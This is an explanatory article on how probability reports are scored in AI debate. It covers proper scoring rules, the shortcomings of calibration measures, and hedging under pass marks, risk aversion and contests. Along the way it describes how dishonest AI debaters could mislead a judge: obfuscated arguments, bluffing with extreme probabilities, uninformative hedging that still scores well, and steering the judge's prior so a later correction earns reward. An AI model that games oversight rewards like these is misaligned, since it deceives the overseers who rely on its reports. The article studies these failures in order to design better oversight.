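# Hedged probabilities in AI debate: do calibration scores reward debaters for saying nothing useful?

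## Why would debaters be asked for probabilities, and how are they scored?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever checks their work. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which argued better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train such systems. The judge's decisions serve as the reward, so a system that keeps losing learns to give answers that withstand criticism. After training, users can take the system's first answer without staging a debate. The method depends on an assumption, which the paper treats as something to test, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

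A judge can follow debaters who know more than the judge does because the debate is short. In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't discuss beaches or air fares. The full case for either answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too big to show to anyone. The debaters follow one path through it, each steering towards the other's apparent weak points. If a strong opponent can find nothing wrong along that path, that is some evidence that the unexplored branches are sound too.

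Free conversation turned out to be a poor way to trace such a path. In experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, people stood in for the AI debaters and argued over physics puzzles, and the dishonest side could often dodge a question or change the subject. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the stricter rules that resulted. Each debater backs its position with two to four subclaims, and the opponent may object to any of them. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, with subclaims of its own, and this repeats until a last round, which the judge decides. Whoever wins that round wins the debate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support that total, the debater must give a false count for some part of the range, such as five primes up to 10, and then support that with another false count,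 such as two primes from 6 to 10. The judge then only has to notice that 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10.

The evidence that debate helps is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker language models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain and sometimes did worse. Debate has had at least one clear success as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report on models that a Google DeepMind team trained on competition mathematics with another model as judge. Rewarding a lone model based on the judge's verdicts led to lower peak accuracy than rewarding it based on the true answers, and adding a debate opponent closed about 45% of that gap.

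### From hidden flaws to stated probabilities

The rules with subclaims assume that a debater who knows an argument is wrong can also find where it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption often fails. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know is flawed but neither can say where. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor in practice, though a quick test proves that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these steps is false, but can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, but they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying.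 When such an argument is long, the honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A debater that can only call a step "true" or "false" can't report how likely it thinks the step is to hold. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and exactly one hidden flaw. An honest debater with no idea where the flaw is thinks any given step is 99% likely to hold. Whether it accepts the step or objects to it, it misreports what it believes.

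Irving and colleagues had already wanted debaters to give numbers, for a different reason. Some good arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence, and an opponent could unfairly defeat one by showing that a single piece is weak. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) later built a protocol on stated probabilities, in which one debater's only task is to estimate the probabilities of the other's subclaims.

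### The 2020 scheme

When debaters state probabilities, the simple rule that the better answer wins no longer works. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that the honest debater rates at 98% and the dishonest one at 99.99%. The honest figure is correct, but the claim proves true 98 times out of 100, and each time the higher number looks better and the dishonest debater wins. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

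Their remedy was to score the numbers and train debaters on the expected score, so that the size of a loss counts as well as its frequency. Their score is based on the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a debater gave to the correct answer. Higher scores are better, and zero is perfect. A debater who says 70% scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the claim is true and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it is false.

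Barnes and Christiano don't work their example through, but the sum is short. Take 100 claims like the one above, of which 98 prove true and two prove false:

- The honest debater loses 0.02 on each true claim and 3.91 on each false one, for a total of about −9.8.
- The bluffer loses almost nothing on the true claims and 9.21 on each false one, for a total of about −18.4.

So the bluffer scores higher on 98 claims but still has a much lower total. The average difference, about 0.09 per claim, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance between the two forecasts, which is how much log score a debater loses on average by stating one probability when the other is correct.

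Barnes and Christiano also describe their score informally as the "amount of evidence for one debater over another", which fits because the score is logarithmic. As *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out, a forecaster's log scores on independent events add up to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to all the actual outcomes together. For example, a debater who gives 70% and 80% to two independent claims that both prove true gets a total of ln 0.56, or −0.58. The difference between two debaters' totals therefore measures how many times more probable one debater made the actual outcomes than the other did.

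In 2018, Irving and colleagues saw a problem with counting only wins. In Go, a player who is behind will start a large, reckless fight because the margin of defeat doesn't matter. They expected losing debaters to gamble too, perhaps by lying, and suggested that the judge could give a graded score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or loss.

The scheme needed one more rule because steps in an argument can depend on each other. Suppose an argument rests on claims A and B, and the honest debater knows that exactly one is false but not which. It can honestly give each claim 50%. Multiplying those numbers gives a 25% chance that both hold, but the debater knows the chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters answer each question on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers were right. A then gets 50%, and B, given A, gets 0%. The 50% for A is also relevant to hedging,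 because it is honest and becomes informative when combined with the answer for B.

None of this solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano list the scoring rule among their fixes for earlier difficulties, and say that debate rules with all those fixes still fail when the flaw in an argument is hidden.

### What makes a score proper

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. If a debater gives 70% to each of ten subclaims and seven prove true, it is perfectly calibrated on them; if only five do, it is off by 20 percentage points. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) measures it by comparing each forecast with the average outcome over every occasion when the forecaster gave that forecast.

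The Brier score, by contrast, applies to one answer at a time. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An answer of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas under the log score a debater who says 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

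According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability it actually believes. The rule is strictly proper if no other answer does equally well, which is true of both the Brier and log scores.

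*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) splits the expected Brier penalty for a forecaster who believes p and states q into two terms, p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first comes from the uncertainty of the claim itself, and the forecaster's report can't change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. A debater who believes 80% and says so expects a penalty of 0.16. Saying either 90% or 70% raises it to 0.17, so shading a belief towards the middle is penalised as much as exaggerating it by the same amount.

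*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one score as an example of a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. This score depends only on whether the stated probability was on the correct side of 50%. A debater who believes 95% can say 51% without lowering its score, so it has no reason to tell the judge how sure it is.

People use "calibration" loosely for all of these. Guan and Hou (2026), for instance, call a Brier score a "calibration penalty" in *When Debate Fails*. This causes problems only when somebody rewards calibration in the narrow sense of agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, because that agreement is not a proper scoring rule and doesn't, by itself, favour a debater that knows more.

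### Where the outcomes come from

Calculating any of these scores requires knowing whether the subclaim was true, but debate is meant for questions where the judge can't tell. One solution is to train on questions with known answers. Guan and Hou used multiple-choice questions about long passages of text and had larger language models label the subclaims true or false, by majority vote over repeated checks. They then penalised the model supplying the probabilities by (y − p)² for each subclaim, where y is the label. The hope is that what the model learns on these questions carries over to questions that nobody can check.

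The other source is the judge, who rules on the last subclaim when the debate has narrowed far enough. This works without an answer key, but the judge has to make very fine judgements. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the largest disagreement at the bottom of the tree was roughly 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure before the honest debater came out ahead. They thought this was probably too much to expect. A proper score also rewards honest forecasts of whatever outcome is used for scoring, so if that outcome is the judge's ruling, a debater does best by predicting the ruling, including the judge's mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiment, which did not score probabilities, used the judge's decision as the reward in the debate runs, and used the known answers to measure the trained models' accuracy and to reward the model trained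 for comparison.

### Ten answers of 50%

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, but warned that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Scored probabilities make that strategy easy to carry out. Suppose one debater lays out a ten-step argument and the other has to give the probability that each step is true. If the second debater writes 50% every time and five of the steps are true, its calibration is perfect. Its Brier penalty is 0.25 on every step, true or false, while a bolder debater who wrote 90% on a false step would get a penalty of 0.81. Taken literally, and treating the steps as independent, the ten answers imply a one in 1,024 chance that the whole argument holds, but the debater need not believe that. It may give the same ten numbers for every argument, sound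 or unsound, in which case the judge can't use them to decide which arguments to trust or which step to examine next.

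## What does answering one half cost under different scores?

A debater that answers 50% to every subclaim may receive no penalty or a heavy one, depending on the score. If half the subclaims are true, the debater is perfectly calibrated. It can still have a poor Brier score, because that score also depends on resolution, or how well the answers separate true subclaims from false ones, and a constant answer doesn't separate them at all.

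### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts. Put all the subclaims that received the same stated probability into one group. For each group, call the stated probability q and the share of subclaims that proved true f. Call the share of all subclaims that proved true b, the base rate. Then, averaging over subclaims so that larger groups count for more:

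Brier score = average of (q − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

- **Reliability** is the average of (q − f)². It is the calibration error, so lower is better.
- **Resolution** is the average of (f − b)². It is high when the debater's answers separate the true subclaims from the false ones, and it counts in the debater's favour.
- **Uncertainty** is b(1 − b), which the debater can't affect. As *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* explains, it equals the Brier score of somebody who only ever states the base rate.

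Suppose a debater can sort 100 subclaims, half of them true, into two piles of 50, with 45 true subclaims in one pile and five in the other. The table shows the results of four ways the debater could report this.

| Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
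| 95% and 5% | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0925 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The debater that answers 95% and 5% is slightly overconfident, so it scores worse on calibration alone than the debater that always answers 50%, even though its answers give the judge nearly all the available information. Its Brier score is much better.

The last row is a partial hedge. This debater moves its probabilities towards 50% but still keeps the two piles apart, and its calibration error is the worst in the table. If it moved further in, to 51% and 49%, the error would rise to 0.152. At exactly 50%, the two piles merge into one group, half of it true, and the error drops to zero. A debater rewarded only for calibration therefore has a reason to hedge fully rather than partially. The sudden drop comes from how the score groups forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*,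 point out that the score counts a forecast of 69.9% separately from one of 70%, and they propose smoother versions that treat nearby forecasts alike.

Answering 50% is safe only if about half of the subclaims are true. If 90 out of 100 are true, answering 50% every time gives a calibration error of 0.16. A debater who answers 90% every time is calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09 without revealing which subclaims are true. Most steps of a plausible argument probably hold, so the evasive answer in a real debate may well be a high number.

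*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that any proper score, not just the Brier score, can be split in the same kind of way. In the example above, the log score's penalty per subclaim is 0.693 for the constant 50%, 0.325 for the accurate 90% and 10%, and 0.346 for the overconfident 95% and 5%.

### The cost of a hedge under a proper score

Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use "hedging" for any departure from what the forecaster believes, in either direction. In debate, the concern is departures towards the uninformative value, but the same calculation covers both directions. Suppose a debater believes a subclaim has probability p but states q. Its expected penalty is p times the penalty for q if the subclaim is true, plus (1 − p) times the penalty for q if it is false. The extra expected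 penalty from misreporting is this total minus the expected penalty for stating p.

For the Brier score, the cost is the misreporting term given earlier, (p − q)².

For the log score, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Subtracting the honest debater's penalty leaves

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the KL distance from the previous section, now with the debater's own belief in the place of the correct probability. The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.

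A debater that believes a claim is 90% likely but reports 50% therefore has an expected loss of 0.4² = 0.16 under the Brier score. Under the log score, the expected loss is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats. The expected losses for other beliefs are as follows.

| Belief | Brier cost | Log cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
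| 99% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

These penalties match Murphy's table. The debater that says 50% throughout scores 0.16 worse than the accurate one, entirely because of missing resolution. The debater that says 60% and 40% scores 0.09 worse, which is (0.9 − 0.6)², entirely because of poor reliability. A proper score penalizes both kinds of hedge by the same formula, whereas a calibration score penalizes only the second.

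The Brier score penalizes small hedges only slightly. If a debater assigns 90% to a claim but reports 80%, its expected penalty rises by 0.01, a sixteenth of the increase from reporting 50%. A debater that assigns 60% also adds only 0.01 by reporting 50%. The score therefore discourages hedging strongly when the debater is well informed, but only weakly when it is slightly better informed than the judge. This is a real weakness if the argument depends on many points where the debater has only a slight advantage.

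Near the ends of the scale, the log score also penalizes an error toward the extreme more than an equal error toward one half. A debater that believes 90% loses 0.03 nats on average by saying 81% and 0.14 nats by saying 99%, while the average Brier loss is 0.0081 for either. This asymmetry is one of several reasons for a debater that isn't sure what it believes to hedge, even under a proper score.

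### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A debater can look calibrated without even knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of events and the forecaster picks a method. It shows that a forecaster who randomises can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the sequence. If the forecaster didn't randomise, an adversary could defeat any fixed method by making each event happen exactly when the stated probability was below 50%.

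Foster and Hart later found a simple method that works, which they call forecast hedging. The name comes from finance, because the forecaster offsets old errors with new ones. It can do this without answering near 50%. Suppose a debater answers in multiples of 10% and learns after each answer whether the subclaim was true. For each percentage, it keeps a running count of how many subclaims given that percentage proved true, minus how many should have if the percentage were accurate.

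Suppose a debater has answered 40% ten times and six of those subclaims proved true, two more than expected, so the gap at 40% is +2. It has also answered 50% ten times and four proved true, one fewer than expected, so the gap at 50% is −1. For the next subclaim, it says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds, weights that make the two gaps cancel. If the subclaim is true, answering 40% would worsen the record at 40%, while answering 50% would improve the record at 50%. If it is false, the reverse holds. Averaged over the random choice, the record hardly changes either way.

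The debater can always find such a pair of neighbouring percentages, unless some percentage has a gap of exactly zero, in which case it states that one. The gap can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, so its sign must change somewhere in between. With steps of 10%, a slight variant of the method keeps the average calibration error to about five percentage points in the long run, and finer steps reduce it further. The debater never has to read the subclaim, because it is only correcting its past record, which Foster and Hart call "backcasting".

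The method needs feedback after every answer, so a debater that learns the outcomes only after the debate can't use it within that debate. It could still learn the base rate over many rounds of training and always give that as its answer. This works less well, because a constant answer becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes. For example, if every subclaim in a batch is true, a debater that always says 50% is off by 50 percentage points.

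Calibration is still worth having. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who hears a forecast of rain in an unfamiliar city. If forecasts there are calibrated, the traveller can apply a personal rule, such as carrying an umbrella above 70%, without first studying the local forecasting record. A debate judge is in a similar position. Foster and Hart also describe an online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than an uncalibrated forecast suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

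A judge with a long enough record of a debater's forecasts and their outcomes can correct the calibration without the debater's help. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that same forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by the full amount of the calibration error. This holds for any sequence of events. The correction would change the forecasts of the debater that says 60% and 40% to 90% and 10%, but it would leave the forecasts of the debater that always says 50% at 50%. The judge still needs the debater to separate the subclaims that are likely to be true from those that are likely to be false. Foster and Hart conclude that anyone testing for expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone.

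### Do calibration measures favour the truth?

An informed debater often does worse on calibration by reporting what it knows than by reporting something else. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected result, or nearly the best, by stating them. Proper scores meet this condition by definition, but the paper found that all existing calibration measures were far from truthful.

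The most popular measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, without the squaring in Murphy's reliability term. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which every event has a different true probability between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster states a different probability for each event, so the observed frequency for each stated probability comes from a single event and is either 0 or 1. Every gap is therefore at least one third. If a forecaster always says 50%, all the events count towards the same observed frequency, and the gap shrinks as events accumulate.

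With 100 subclaims, the honest debater's expected ECE in this example is about 0.48, and the hedger's is about 0.04. The honest debater's Brier score is better, but only by 0.009, because its probabilities stay close to 50%. This suggests that mixing the measures is risky, because adding ECE to the Brier score as a penalty with a weight of about 2% would be enough to give the hedger the better total score.

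Practitioners usually sort the answers into broader bins, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the sampling error of an honest forecaster whose answers spread over m bins with that of a forecaster who always says 50%. For n events, the honest forecaster's error is of order √(m/n) and the other's is of order 1/√n, so the forecaster who always says 50% still looks better by a factor of roughly √m.

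Hartline and colleagues also prove, more generally, that replacing any set of answers with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes were. This holds for ECE and its variants, and for smoother measures such as the distance to calibration. A debater that says 90% and 10% equally often would therefore always do at least as well on these measures by saying 50% throughout.

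#### A measure that is truthful when all answers come first

Hartline and colleagues then built a calibration measure that is exactly truthful, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). For a given cut-off, it splits the answers into those below and those above, adds up the errors (stated probability minus outcome) in each group, and squares each total. It then adds the two squares and divides by the square of the number of events. The score is the average of this result over all possible cut-offs.

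Ordinary binned measures divide by the size of each bin, so a forecaster gains by merging bins. ATB does not divide by bin size. For honest answers about independent events, the expected total is then the same however the events are binned, because the variances of independent events add up, so a forecaster gains nothing by rearranging them.

ATB gives debaters only a weak incentive to answer the 100 subclaims honestly instead of hedging. Suppose each subclaim is equally likely to come from the 90% pile or the 10% pile. The honest debater's expected score is 0.0009, and a constant 50% gets 0.0025. The difference, 0.0016, is a hundredth of the 0.16 difference on the Brier score, and it shrinks further as the batch grows. The hedger's score on a single batch has a standard deviation of about 0.0035, more than twice the difference, and multiplying the scores by 100 would multiply this noise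 too. If the debater knows the batch contains exactly 50 subclaims of each kind, answering 50% throughout gets the same score as answering honestly.

Lu and colleagues show that, on average, a calibrated hedger can do no better than such a tie. Under any truthful measure of this type, a calibrated forecaster never has a higher expected error than a less informative calibrated forecaster. Their guarantees for slightly miscalibrated forecasters may not apply to debaters, which would be language models trained with instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. They warn that such training can leave a model's stated probabilities so far off that the guarantees may fail.

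The proof also needs independent outcomes, which the steps of an argument often don't have.

#### When the outcomes arrive one at a time

Exact truthfulness is harder if the debater sees each outcome before giving its next answer, because it can then use later answers to offset earlier calibration errors. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with blocks of three events: a fair coin flip, an event that certainly won't happen and an event that certainly will. The honest answers are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over many blocks the coin flips won't split exactly evenly, so the honest forecaster's calibration will be slightly off. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for each flip, but waits for the result before answering the other two. If the flip comes up 1, it says 50% for the event that certainly won't happen. If the flip comes up 0, it says 50% for the event that certainly will. Exactly half of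 the events it gave 50% then happen, so its calibration is perfect.

In each block, this forecaster answered one half on a question even though it knew the answer for certain. This doubled its average Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

Their remedy is to score a random half of the events, so that the forecaster can't tell which past errors it needs to offset. Under the resulting measure, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful and also meet two basic conditions, even if the outcomes are independent. The conditions are completeness, which requires a calibrated forecaster's error to go to zero as data accumulate, and soundness, which requires that a miscalibrated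 forecaster's error does not.

The proof relies on rare runs of bad luck. Suppose a forecaster honestly says 50% for a long series of coin flips and every one comes up 0. If the remaining events are all certain to happen, the forecaster will look better calibrated by continuing to say 50% than by honestly switching to 100%, because the later 1s will balance the earlier 0s. Such runs are so rare that the advantage from lying can be made exponentially small, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures that achieve this, partly by including a small amount of squared error (the Brier score).

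Combining proper scores can also remove the incentive to forecast honestly. U-calibration, for example, takes the worst case over all proper scores. Honest forecasting is optimal under each score separately, but according to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), it is not optimal under U-calibration.

Proper scores avoid the impossibility result because they aren't complete. Someone who correctly says 50% for every flip of a fair coin gets a Brier score of 0.25, however many flips there are. This is a defect in a calibration measure but not in a reward for debaters, since the designer wants to reward them for separating likely claims from unlikely ones as well as for calibration. The literature on truthful calibration therefore gives a designer little reason to replace the Brier or log score, and good reason to keep ordinary calibration measures out of the reward.

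### Information relative to the judge's prior

Whether an answer of 50% gives the judge any information depends on what the judge already thought. The examples so far have assumed that it gives none.

Let π be the judge's probability for a subclaim before hearing from the debater. Suppose the debater is calibrated and reports p, so subclaims given this report are true with frequency p. The judge's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − π)² if the judge sticks with π, and p(1 − p) if the judge adopts the report. Adopting the report therefore improves the judge's expected score by (p − π)².

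A report of 50% is therefore worth nothing to a judge who was already at 50%. To a judge who was wrongly at 90%, it is worth 0.16, the same as a calibrated report of 90% is worth to a judge at 50%. This case is likely to come up in debates, because one debater may present a shaky step with great confidence, and the other can then help most by truthfully saying that the step is as likely to be wrong as right. On the log score, the value of a report is the KL distance from p to π. Moving the judge from 90% to 50% is worth 0.51 nats, more than the 0.37 nats for moving a judge from 50% to 90%.

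If the judge's prior is the base rate for every subclaim, the average value of calibrated reports equals Murphy's resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives reliability and resolution as differences between the Brier scores of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts, and a reference forecast that the evaluator can choose quite freely. The reference does not have to be the base rate. Using the judge's prior instead measures what the debater added for that judge.

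The same reasoning covers debaters that aren't calibrated. If the judge starts at π, the correct probability is p, and the judge believes a debater who states q, the judge gains (p − π)² − (p − q)². For a judge at 50% and a correct probability of 90%, an underconfident report of 70% gains the judge 0.12, three quarters of the 0.16 gained from a report of 90%. An overconfident report of 95% gains 0.1575. The gain is negative only when the report is further from the correct probability than the judge's initial probability was.

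A designer can reward debaters directly for this improvement. Once the outcome y is known (1 for true, 0 for false), the reward is (π − y)² − (q − y)². The debater's answer q appears only in the second term, which is the ordinary Brier penalty, so the reward is proper as long as π is fixed in advance. But a debater that can influence π could first persuade the judge to assign 90% to a subclaim that it knows is 50% likely, then report 50% and gain 0.16 on average for correcting a mistake it caused. The judge should therefore record a prior before the debater has said anything about the subclaim.

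The form of the reward matters too. Weather forecasters usually express improvement as one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to a reference score. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that this measure stays proper if the reference score comes from other data. Except in very large samples, it is not proper if the reference is the base rate of the same events being forecast, because the divisor then depends on how those events turn out. When nearly everything in a batch proves true, the divisor is small and errors count for more, so a forecaster who expects such a batch gains by stating somewhat higher probabilities than it believes. Subtracting the forecaster's score from the reference score, instead of dividing, avoids this problem.

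Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score gives every uninformative answer exactly zero, at least among scores that add up or average separate results for each event. For all constant answers to do equally well, a small change in the stated probability would have to lower the penalty in one outcome and raise it in the other by the same ratio everywhere on the scale. Under a proper score, that ratio has to vary with the stated probability, because otherwise forecasters with different beliefs would have no reason to give different answers. Under the Brier score, if half of the subclaims are true, a constant 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 and a constant 90% gets 0.41, though neither helps the judge work out which subclaims are true.

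Under the reward above, a debater that repeats the judge's prior always gets zero. This makes it easy to see that the debater added nothing, but it doesn't increase the penalty for hedging. A debater that believes 90% and says 50% still scores 0.16 less in expectation than if it had said 90%, whatever the judge's prior.

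## When does hedging pay even though the score is proper?

A proper score makes honesty optimal for a debater that only wants to maximise its expected score and has no way to learn more. Debaters may not fit this description. If a designer turns the score into a pass or fail, the average no longer matters. A debater may also be rewarded for beating its opponent or convincing the judge. And if learning more takes work, it may choose to remain uninformed.

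### Pass marks and risk aversion

Suppose a debater's score on each subclaim is 1 − (outcome − report)², which is 1 minus the Brier score, and the designer penalises any score below 0.7. A debater that considers a subclaim 80% likely and reports 80% gets 0.96 if it is true and 0.36 if it is false, for an average of 0.84. If it reports 50%, it gets 0.75 either way. The honest report has the higher average but is penalised one time in five, while the hedge is never penalised. Any report between about 45% and 55% is equally safe, so a debater whose only goal is to avoid the penalty can report 50% even on a subclaim it considers 99% likely.

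Raising the pass mark to 0.8 doesn't restore the incentive to be honest. No report now passes whether the claim is true or false, but a debater that believes 80% passes four times in five whether it says 56%, 80% or 100%, so it has no reason to report its actual belief. Applying the pass mark to the average score over several subclaims works better. With ten independent subclaims at 80%, the honest debater's average falls below 0.7 only about 3% of the time, and with a hundred it almost never does. However, the steps of an argument are often true or false together, in which case averaging protects the honest debater less.

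A pass mark is a crude case of risk aversion, which means accepting a lower average payoff in exchange for less variation. Economists represent this with a utility function that flattens as the payoff rises. If the debater's utility is the square root of the score above, its best report is about 74% when it believes 80%, and about 83% when it believes 90%. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that every risk-averse agent moves its report towards 50%, and that more risk-averse agents move further. The proof covers all proper scores that give a 50% report the same score whatever the answer, including the Brier and log scores. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, reach the same conclusion for true-or-false questions, and find that reports are compressed when there are more than two possible answers.

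Armantier and Treich also tested this on 301 people, mostly students, in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each participant considered 30 events involving a roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments, each corresponding to a probability report under a quadratic score. On average, they overstated low probabilities and understated high ones, switching from one to the other near 50%.

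Paying participants ten times as much moved their answers closer to the middle, even though the top payment then slightly exceeded a new graduate's monthly salary. When participants only imagined the large payments and received a flat fee, their answers moved less towards the middle but were noisier. So a designer can't count on larger rewards to prevent hedging. In theory, larger payments can either increase or reduce hedging, depending on how an agent's risk aversion changes with the size of the payments.

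The pull was stronger for events whose probabilities were hard to work out, such as a range for the sum of the two dice, than for simple events with the same probability. Standard expected-utility theory predicts no difference, so risk aversion probably isn't the whole explanation.

An AI debater trained on expected score, as Barnes and Christiano proposed, has no built-in reason to be risk-averse. But a designer can create a reason to hedge by adding a pass mark or capping the reward for very good answers. A cap removes part of the benefit of being confident and right, while the penalty for being confident and wrong stays the same.

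#### Lottery payments

The usual remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning. In the example above, the designer could draw the pass mark at random between 0 and 1, independently of the debater's answer. The chance of passing then equals the score, so the honest debater passes 84% of the time and the hedger 75%. A debater that wants to pass as often as possible should now be honest, whatever its attitude to risk. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposed a general version in which a forecaster wins a prize if its error is smaller than a random number.

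Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that this remedy can make people hedge. They told undergraduates the probability that a computer had selected a red urn and asked them to report it, so the students had just read the correct answer. A lottery of this kind decided whether each student won $8. They told all the students that accurate reporting gave them the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 also saw exactly how each report changed their chances, a second group saw this and got a calculator, and a third saw no numbers about the incentives.

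| Information about the incentives | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% | Reports shifted towards 50%, probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances shown | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Some participants explained their strategy. One had noticed that reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn is selected, and mostly reported that. The arithmetic is the same as in the pass-mark example, except that here hedging lowers the overall chance of winning. The loss is small, which is part of the problem. If a student is told that one urn has an 80% chance of being selected, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point. But if the less likely urn is selected, their chance of winning is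 51% instead of 36%.

Measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who hedged. Danz and colleagues also removed the forecasting task and asked 162 people to choose among the lotteries alone. Most didn't choose the one with the highest chance of winning. When the red lottery had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% chose options nearer the middle than the best one, and 19.8% chose options nearer the extreme.

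Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull to the centre. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such incentive mechanisms with asking people online without paying for accuracy. They reported that the mechanisms' theoretical advantages didn't always produce better data.

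These results only partly apply to AI debaters. The students hedged because they read the payoffs and disliked them. A model that learns from rewards doesn't have to understand the rule, and if it already maximises expected score, a lottery only adds noise to its training. A language model that reads the scoring rule in its instructions may be more like the students. Danz and colleagues suggest asking people coarser questions with starker rewards, such as which outcome is more likely. That would make hedging harder, but the judge would learn less from each answer.

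### Contests reward exaggeration

In Barnes and Christiano's example, a bluffer who says 99.99% about claims that are 98% likely usually beats the honest debater despite a lower expected log score. So a reward for winning can favour a report that has a worse expected score under a proper scoring rule, and in this example it favours overconfidence rather than hedging.

The numbers needn't be so extreme. In Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues' *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and the other says 90%. If the first is honest, it gets the better score only when the event doesn't happen, so it expects to win 20% of the time. If it says 91%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it expects 80% of the time. The other forecaster then has a reason to go higher still. If a coin flip settles ties, they stop raising their forecasts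 only when both say 100%.

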